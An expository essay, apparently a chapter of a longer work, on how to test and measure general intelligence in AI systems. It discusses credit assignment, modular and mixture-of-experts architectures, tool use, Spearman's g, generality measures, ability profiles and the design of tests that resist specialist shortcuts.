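Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements made to AI models after their original training. Most of these improved performance by as much as a more than 5-fold increase in training compute would have, and some by as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. The figures come from existing results rather than new experiments, and they describe systems from 2023 or earlier. Prompting, tools and choosing among several solutions take effect when someone uses the model, while fine-tuning changes what the model has stored.

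Fine-tuning would have achieved very little if the same money had been spent on an untrained model, so a gain of 5 for 1 per cent of the cost does not mean that it deserves most of the credit. Compute-equivalent gain measures what an improvement adds to a model that has already been trained, so it depends on the order of the steps. It also depends on the test. Where extra training barely raises the score, even a small improvement counts as an enormous gain. On questions about this morning's news, the gain from a browser would be infinite, because no amount of earlier training could match it.

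### From the product to its makers

The argument that a program's skill shows only its makers' intelligence seems right for a lookup table whose writers chose every reply, but it is harder to apply to a hand-written chess engine. Suppose the engine's code is a million bits long. Naming one move out of 32 takes 5 bits, so listing the engine's 40 moves in a game takes 200 bits, and after 5,000 games the list would be as long as the code. If the engine keeps playing well in new positions, its makers cannot simply have stored all those moves. They may have written a rule that produces them, but the engine still has to apply it, and makers who lose to their own engine could not have chosen its moves themselves.

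The makers' intelligence is more visible in the choice of method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) notes that earlier chess programs could not be adapted to other problems "without significant human effort". Such a program can find a good move in a new position, but only its makers can adapt it to a new game. How much of the skill is the makers' depends on which of these tasks the tester has in mind.

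Even the knowledge stored in a trained network may not come from its designers. AlphaGo Zero's designers supplied the rules of Go, a form of network, a search and a way of learning, but no examples of expert play. The program won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version that had beaten a champion. The network that learned from Stockfish, by contrast, got much of its skill from Stockfish's searches. A language model gets much of its knowledge from the people who wrote its training text, most of whom had no part in designing it.

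Applied to people, the argument from makers would mean that a chess champion's skill shows only the intelligence of natural selection, which shaped the human brain. The programmers' credit for the engine would pass to natural selection too, so all the credit would go to a process that Yudkowsky, in *Optimization*, calls stupid by human standards. Restricting the argument to makers who had a purpose would avoid this odd result, but then an evolved system and a designed one with identical workings would deserve different amounts of credit for the same play.

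In the same post, Yudkowsky suggests that instead of asking whether a system had a maker, it would be more useful to measure "the degree of prior cognitive optimization required" to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. This measure would count earlier design work against a system. A table that needed a thoughtful author for every entry would score worse than a short learning program that reached the same skill. Chollet also discounts what a system starts with, but he measures it as information, while Yudkowsky would measure the work of finding that information. The two measures can differ because a short program may have taken centuries to invent.

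Making a system may require less work than actually went into it. Natural selection took billions of years to produce the human brain, but a better process might have needed far less. A system's history therefore gives at most an upper limit on the work required, and finding the true minimum would mean knowing the most efficient way to make the system.

One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that a person with a junkyard and the internet could build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island the same person could perhaps build only a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this is why he speaks of optimisation processes rather than optimisers, because producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. Another reader asked whether building a wagon in 1850 took more or better optimisation than building a car in 1950. No one in the discussion answered, and doing so would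 require deciding how much of the earlier history to count.

The effect of adding that history depends on the rule for dividing credit. Suppose neither training nor search could do anything without the design of the program that scores 20 bits, and nobody would have designed it if natural selection had not produced designers. The table shows how the Shapley credits change as the tester adds these phases.

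| Phases counted | Search | Training | Design | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and search | 8.5 | 11.5 | – | – |
| Design as well | 4.8 | 6.3 | 8.8 | – |
| Natural selection as well | 3.4 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

If every earlier necessary phase gets a share of the credit, a long enough list of phases would leave almost nothing for the search. If credit is assigned in order of time, the search gets 12 bits in every row, because the program could score 8 bits before it searched and 20 afterwards. The earlier phases can explain how the program reached 8 bits, but they get no credit for the 12 bits added by the search.

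Historically, the regress from product to maker stops at natural selection, which had no maker. A tester dividing credit can stop it at any stated starting point. A tester who starts at a person's birth credits everything the person has learned since, while one who starts when a chess position appears on the board credits only the thinking that follows. Comparisons between people and machines need matching starting points. Someone who compares everything a champion has learned since childhood with only what an engine works out during a game credits the champion with years of training and the engine with none.

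## How modularity affects what a test shows

A score covers only tasks the system has already done, however a tester divides the credit for it. People usually care more about tasks the system has not done yet. A company that gives a system 20 puzzles has no interest in those particular puzzles, and expects a system that solves them to solve others too.

This expectation involves two steps. The first goes from the 20 puzzles to the pool from which the tester drew them. If the draw was random, this is ordinary sampling, like Shieber's darts, and it works whatever is inside the system. The second goes from the pool to tasks outside it. Sampling can't justify this step, so the tester has to assume that whatever solved the tasks in the pool would also work elsewhere. That assumption is often fair for a person, but it may be false for a system built from special-purpose parts.

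### Specialists behind a switch

Suppose a developer collects many small programs, including one for chess puzzles, one for number series and one for translating menus. A switch identifies each type of task and sends the task to the right program. The programs never fail on the tasks they cover, but they cannot work together, and the system fails on any task that no program covers.

If a judge draws 20 tasks at random from a large pool, and the specialists cover 95 per cent of that pool, the system has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of solving all 20. If the judge requires at least 18 correct answers instead, the system has a 92 per cent chance of passing. The table shows how the chance of a perfect score falls as the test gets longer.

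| Number of tasks | Specialists cover 95% of the pool | Specialists cover 99% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | Almost 0% | 5% |

A longer test is therefore good at revealing gaps within the pool. But even a judge who tried every task in the pool would have no evidence about whether the system would fail every task outside it.

The switch also changes what a judge can infer from each success. Suppose a system solves all 20 tasks in a test, two in each of ten subjects. If one method solved them all, and the tasks are about equally hard for it, it probably fails less than 14 per cent of the time, because a method that failed more often would have less than a 5 per cent chance of solving all 20. But if ten specialists solved two tasks each, the chess program's successes are no evidence about the menu translator, and any one specialist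 could fail 77 per cent of the time and still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting both its tasks right.

Average scores can hide the same problem. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, warns that a system can beat the best general methods on average by specialising in a "bucket" of tasks. Suppose a system scores 50 on each of ten games. A trick that raises its score on one game to 100 lifts the average to 55, and so does a better method that adds 5 points to every game. Only the better method gives a reason to expect a higher score on an eleventh game.

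Developers have built such specialists for intelligence tests. A typical question gives the series 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and asks for the next number, which is 127 because each number is twice the previous one plus 1. *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* (Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid, 2015) cites a 2003 program written only to do well on IQ tests. People who practise for these tests improve only to a limited extent, but Besold and colleagues point out that machines should not be expected to have the same limit.

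Someone who needs only tasks from the pool can still rely on the system's score of 95 per cent. Modularity affects what else a tester can infer from that score.

### Skills with and without bolt-ons

Armstrong, who proposed testing systems in environments new to them, suggested in a discussion with readers that it would be strong evidence of general intelligence if an AI built for language could control a robot arm well enough to catch a ball. One reader objected that predicting where a ball will go is very simple once a computer has a three-dimensional model of the scene, so developers could attach a ball-catching program to any AI that passed a purely verbal test.

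Armstrong answered that this is why a system's origin matters. People can be sure that an AI's intelligence is general only if the AI developed such skills without "bolt-ons".

The reader replied that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. An AI might be generally intelligent and still use a special-purpose module for vision, perhaps one it had before its general abilities became powerful. People also rely on dedicated parts of the brain to see, move and understand speech. Their general intelligence could not take over these jobs, which researchers have struggled for decades to program. Armstrong pointed out that people also acquire skills they did not evolve to perform, such as flying planes. The reader agreed, and added that without general intelligence people would just be smart chimps.

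How a system acquired one skill is evidence about whether it can acquire others. Suppose two robots contain the same ball-catching program. One wrote the program itself after watching a few throws, and the other received it from its developers. They catch equally well, so a test of catching should give them the same score. But the first robot has shown that it can produce a program of this kind, so it is more likely than the second to learn to juggle.

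This evidence is useful only if the process that acquired the skill is still part of the system. A neural network may learn to catch by trial and error without any bolt-on module, but once its developers stop training it, it may be unable to learn anything similar. In Chollet's terms, the developers kept the skill program and left out the system that learned it.

A comment under *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that the closest thing to a module for general intelligence might be one that acquires skills. This module would not be very intelligent by itself, but it could produce specialised modules for new subjects. If that is right, a generally intelligent system could contain many specialised modules, and a tester should check whether it can produce new ones.

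### What makes a part a module

A part of a system can be specialised in several ways, and each affects a test differently. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed nine features of mental modules. A typical module deals with a narrow subject, works automatically and quickly, and produces fairly simple outputs. The rest of the mind has no access to its intermediate steps, and the module cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. It has a fixed place in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops on a regular schedule. A part needs most of these features, but not all, to count as a module in Fodor's sense.

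For Fodor, the most important feature of a module is that it cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind. He calls this informational encapsulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates it with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the process that judges length by eye cannot use the measurement.

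Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that reasoning and deciding what to believe were not. Anything people know could turn out to be relevant when they decide what to believe. For example, someone might see how a fact about plants bears on a question in astronomy, but an encapsulated part could not make that connection.

Supporters of "massive modularity", such as the philosopher Peter Carruthers, hold that the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that plan and reason. One of his arguments is that a mind that could consult everything it knew would take too long to reach a decision. Critics answer that a mind could have access to all its knowledge and still consult very little of it each time. Carruthers's modules, unlike Fodor's, may use some information from elsewhere in the mind, though not all of it. The two philosophers can therefore agree that reasoning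 has specialised parts but disagree about whether to call them modules.

A tester needs to know which of these features each part of a system has. If a chess program deals only with chess, its success is not evidence of skill in law. If a system's chess and law programs are also encapsulated, success at each separately is not evidence that the system can answer a question that needs both, such as whether a player broke a tournament contract by deliberately losing from a winning position. But if the parts share information freely, their specialisation matters much less.

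The architecture can also be mixed. One proposal in the debate over massive modularity is that the mind has a few general problem-solving devices with access to a library of specialised programs. Such a mind could pass the same test as a system that only switches between specialised programs, but it could also fall back on its general devices when no program fitted the task.

### Measuring modularity in a trained network

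Researchers who look for modules in a trained neural network can start with either its connections or its behaviour.

A network is clusterable if its units form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. A common measure is

Q = Σ (wᵢ − aᵢ²),

where wᵢ is the share of all connection strength that lies inside group i, aᵢ is the share of connection ends that belong to group i, and the sum covers all the groups. The term aᵢ² is the share that would lie inside the group if the ends were joined at random.

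Suppose a network is divided into two groups, each with half of the connection ends, and 80 per cent of the total connection strength lies within the groups. Random connections would put 50 per cent within them, so Q is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the two groups were completely separate, Q would be 0.5. An algorithm that searches for the grouping with the highest Q will find some structure even in a random network, so researchers should compare the result with those from copies of the network with shuffled weights.

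A high Q does not reveal what the groups do. To find out, researchers can disable one group at a time and measure several skills. The table gives an invented example of a clear result.

| Network | Chess score | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 | 80 |
| Group 1 disabled | 20 | 78 |
| Group 2 disabled | 79 | 25 |

The two skills depend on different parts of the network, so damage does not simply make the harder one fail first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a system functionally dissociable if damage to it has little or no effect on other systems, and strongly localised if it occupies a limited region that serves no other system.

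The second condition is much harder to establish, because the researcher may not have tested the other skills that use the region. Neuroscientists once thought that one area of the human brain was dedicated to recognising faces, but later studies found that it also responds to cars and birds. Jonas and Kording's "Donkey Kong" transistors may likewise have other uses that were not tested.

In mixture-of-experts models, such as the Mixtral model that Dixit and colleagues studied, developers normally train the experts and the router, the small part that selects between them, together to predict text. They do not assign the experts subjects such as chess or law, so the name "expert" is a poor guide to what each one does. The router also makes a new selection at each layer that contains experts. An answer about chess may therefore pass through many experts, whose results go to layers used for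 every subject.

The experts may still specialise, but a researcher has to test for this. For example, one of Mixtral's experts mattered for both arithmetic and naming capital cities, so it was not a module for either. Dividing a large model into experts reduces the computation needed to run it, since only some of the experts are used for each piece of text, but it does not guarantee that different experts have different skills.

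### Routers and tools

A router can also choose between whole models. Suppose a product contains a mathematics model and a law model, each of which correctly answers 90 per cent of questions in its own subject and 20 per cent in the other. If the router picks the right model for 99 per cent of questions, the product correctly answers 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 89 per cent, of them. If the router picks the right model for only 70 per cent, the product's score falls to 69 per cent.

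Test questions tend to be easy to route, because a question on a mathematics test looks like mathematics. But a customer who asks how to split an inheritance among three children may need both models, and the router may choose the wrong one. The same product could then score 89 per cent on the test and 69 per cent in use, although neither model has changed. The developer could also make the product better or worse by changing only the router.

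Tools change the task. If a language model can send positions to a chess engine, a test of chess puzzles measures whether the model copies the position correctly and understands the engine's reply. If the model can search the web, the test may instead measure whether it can find the published solutions. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, give the example of a test of memory for historical events, where a system that looks the events up on the internet shows only that it can search.

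Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind nevertheless recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools and modules, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work, the parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to how the product performs. They acknowledge the drawback that a model seems more intelligent when it has a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

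The problem is smaller if the tester asks a narrower question. A customer who wants to know what the whole product can do should test it with its tools, while a researcher who wants to know whether the model remembers history should remove the search engine. Both can be right about the same system if neither presents their result as the answer to the other's question.

### A general factor without a general part

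Scores on different tests often rise and fall together, and a tester might take this as evidence of a single general ability in the system. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the pattern in people more than a century ago. *General intelligence* cites one of his examples, in which students' scores in French and English had a correlation of 0.67. Squaring this shows that one score predicts about 45 per cent of the variation in the other.

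Spearman attributed such correlations to a common factor, which he called g. In his model, a person's score on each test depends partly on g and partly on something specific to that test. If the correlation between g and the scores is 0.9 for test A and 0.8 for test B, the correlation between the two tests is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers infer g from the correlations between tests rather than observing it directly.

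Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that g need not correspond to any single ability. Suppose each mind has 1,000 small abilities that vary independently of one another, and each test draws on a random selection of them. A person's score is the sum of the abilities the test uses. If two tests use 500 abilities each, they will share about 250, so the correlation between them will be about 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5. In general, if two tests use shares p and q of all the abilities, the correlation is about

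√(p × q).

The model can therefore produce exactly the same correlations as Spearman's. A test that uses 81 per cent of the abilities is equivalent to one with a correlation with g of √0.81 = 0.9, and a test that uses 64 per cent is equivalent to one with a correlation of 0.8. The correlation between the two tests is again about 0.72. Both models predict the same pattern across larger sets of tests, so the correlations alone cannot show which is right. A person with a high g might have one powerful general ability or more of the 1,000 small ones.

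Unlike the specialists behind a switch, each of Thomson's small abilities contributes to many different tests. Specialists that shared nothing would not produce the correlations in this way. But correlations could still appear among many such systems if some developers had more money than others and spent it on every specialist. A general factor would then reflect the developers' budgets. The common factor that may lie behind the scores of the language models that Desai and colleagues tested could have a similar explanation, since training a larger model on more text usually improves it at many things at once.

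The strength of the factor also depends on who takes the tests. Hernández-Orallo reports that Spearman found an average correlation of 0.78 between tests in a group of low ability but only 0.47 in a group of normal ability. Psychologists still dispute the reason. In a 1995 experiment, the difference disappeared and even reversed when researchers gave the abler group harder problems. Hernández-Orallo tested for Spearman's effect in programs that play video games and in very simple artificial agents, and found it in neither.

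These correlations hold across a set of systems and a set of tests, so no single system has a g. Armstrong, discussing human intelligence, called g "a correlation of specialised submodules" and noted that AIs need not have the same correlation. A person who does well at number series probably reasons well about other things, but a developer can't assume the same of a number-series program.

### Separating capability from generality

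A tester who wants to know how general one system is needs a measure that does not depend on a population. Variation in the system's scores is not enough, because it can reflect differences in task difficulty as well as specialization. A specialist's scores vary widely because it does very well at some tasks and badly at others. The scores of a system that solves every easy task and no hard one also vary widely, although it may have no speciality.

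In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and several co-authors proposed a measure that takes difficulty into account. They plot the share of tasks a system solves at each level of difficulty. Capability, written Ψ (psi), is the area under this curve. They then calculate the spread,

S = √[Ψ × (2H − Ψ)],

where H is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves, with each level of difficulty counted equally. Generality is 1 ÷ S. It is highest when the system solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it.

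Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. The generalist in the table solves every task up to level 5. The half-specialist solves every task in half of the subjects, however hard. The last system is the bank of specialists that covers 95 per cent of the pool.

| System | Capability (Ψ) | Average difficulty solved (H) | Spread (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Half-specialist | 5 | 5 | 5 |
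| Specialists covering 95% | 9.5 | 5 | 2.2 |

The first two have the same capability, but the generalist has no spread and therefore infinite generality, while the half-specialist has a generality of only 0.2. To compare results across scales, the researchers also use a normalised version that runs from −1 to +1. The generalist scores +1 and both specialists score 0, because their success does not depend on difficulty. The measure can therefore identify the bank of specialists even though the bank solves 95 per cent of the tasks.

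The researchers measured capability and generality on a test in which people and programs continued series of letters. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people. They solved some difficult series that fit this pattern but failed on simple series that followed others. In another test, 496 people solved mazes, and the correlation between capability and normalised generality was only 0.03, so knowing how capable someone was at mazes barely helped predict how general they were.

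The measure can't always identify specialists. A system that covers every subject but makes careless mistakes in 5 per cent of tasks at every level gets the same result as the bank that covers 95 per cent of subjects. A tester can tell them apart by giving them similar tasks again, because the bank will keep failing in the subjects it lacks, while the other system's mistakes will vary from one attempt to the next.

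The result also depends on how the tester defines difficulty. If the tester rates a task as harder when fewer people can do it, multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head is very hard, and a calculator will look like an extreme specialist. In the letter test, the researchers instead based difficulty on how much information and computation it takes to produce each series. Under either definition, a test based on a pool of tasks cannot measure ability in subjects that the pool leaves out.

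### Profiles instead of one score

Reporting several scores also avoids hiding a system's weaknesses in an average. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* discusses a list of 14 abilities for both people and AI, and argues that testers cannot simply use human tests to measure them in machines. Burnell and colleagues propose ten. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these together.

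They recommend testing each faculty with a variety of hidden tasks and giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile shows what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. For example, the system might beat 99 per cent of them in memory but only 20 per cent in social cognition.

Beating the median person on all ten faculties is a stricter standard than it first appears. One person in 1,024 would meet it if the faculties were independent, and half of all people would if they were perfectly correlated. The true figure is somewhere between the two and depends on how strongly the faculties are correlated in people.

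Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and researchers have yet to establish how the faculties relate to practical work. They also deliberately left how a system produces its results out of their framework. A system made of ten separate specialists could therefore get a good profile, at least on the basic faculties. The two composite faculties would be harder for it because they require combining abilities. But a developer could add specialists for these tests too, if their tasks were predictable enough.

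### Strange intelligence

A profile also makes it easier to see that a machine may combine strengths and weaknesses that rarely occur together in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that people should expect such combinations. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they think there are too many goals and environments to combine into one scale without arbitrary choices.

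Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. Image classifiers, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to see. Critics have treated this as proof that the classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that the classifiers respond consistently to features that people don't notice. They also point out that people fall for optical illusions, but nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence.

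The argument also applies to isolated successes. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but this does not show that they have the other abilities that tend to go with a high IQ in people. Critics who point to one absurd mistake and enthusiasts who point to one brilliant result both assume that a machine's abilities go together as a person's do.

A failure can still be useful evidence. Suppose a system with a general grasp of pictures would make an absurd mistake once in 1,000 pictures, and a patchwork of tricks would make one in 20. The chance of at least one such mistake in ten pictures is 1 per cent for the first and 40 per cent for the second, so a mistake would strongly favour the patchwork. But nobody knows these rates for an unfamiliar kind of machine, and human rates may be badly wrong. A tester who finds a mistake should therefore look for others like it, to learn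 whether it is isolated or part of a large gap in the system's abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale is also weaker for some comparisons than for others. If one system does better than another on every task that anyone cares about, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. A single number loses more information the less the scores on different tasks agree. How much they agree has to be measured, and it may differ between language models and a mixed collection of chess engines, robots and octopuses.

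### Designing a test for a system built from parts

A tester should first state what counts as the system, including the model version, its router, its tools and any other models it can call. If the parts can be separated, it helps to test the system with and without them. If a language model solves 90 per cent of chess puzzles with an engine and 30 per cent without one, the combined system is good at chess but the model alone is mediocre. When a system is compared with people, Burnell and colleagues think the people should have the same tools.

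Testing combinations of skills is also important, because skills can strengthen or interfere with each other. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with three invented abilities, social, spatial and scientific, whose scores are multiplied to give an intelligence's power. Two specialists with scores of (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) each have a power of 2,500. If they cooperated perfectly, their combined scores would be (100, 100, 5), giving a power of 50,000. If they interfered with each other, the combined scores might be only (21, 21, 5), giving a power of 2,205, less than either specialist alone.

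A comment under the post gives the more practical example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. The planner has to decide how much time to spend charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. Specialists could answer questions about each task, but something has to weigh their answers against one another. Even in Qu's simple string tasks, a model that had learned two operations separately could not chain them.

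A tester can estimate how much accuracy a system loses when it combines skills. Suppose a system reads chess positions from photographs correctly 90 per cent of the time and finds the best move 90 per cent of the time when given the position as text. If its errors are independent and combining the skills adds no others, it should find the best move from a photograph about 81 per cent of the time. If it does so only 40 per cent of the time, combining the skills is causing further errors. Ten skills form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so preparing a specialist for each combination would take a developer a great deal of work.

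The tester should choose the tasks after the developers have finished the system, so that nobody can add a specialist for them. The psychologist Douglas Detterman set a similar condition in the full version of his 2011 challenge to AI researchers to give their systems IQ tests, in which the researchers would not see the tests in advance. The rule has to cover the system's tools as well, because a system with web search can find material that appeared after its developers finished the model.

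As well as being selected late, some of the tasks need to come from subjects that the developers had no reason to expect. If the judge draws 20 new tasks only from the familiar pool, the specialists that cover 95 per cent of it will still get a perfect score 36 per cent of the time. To keep the results comparable, the judge can give the same tasks to several systems whose developers all finished before the draw.

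Such a test becomes less useful once developers have seen it. Hernández-Orallo (2020) describes a cycle in which researchers publish a benchmark, systems soon beat people at it, often by using shortcuts, and researchers then replace it with a harder one. A tester can slow the cycle by keeping some tasks secret, but has to use them sparingly, because a company that runs its own system can record every task the system receives.
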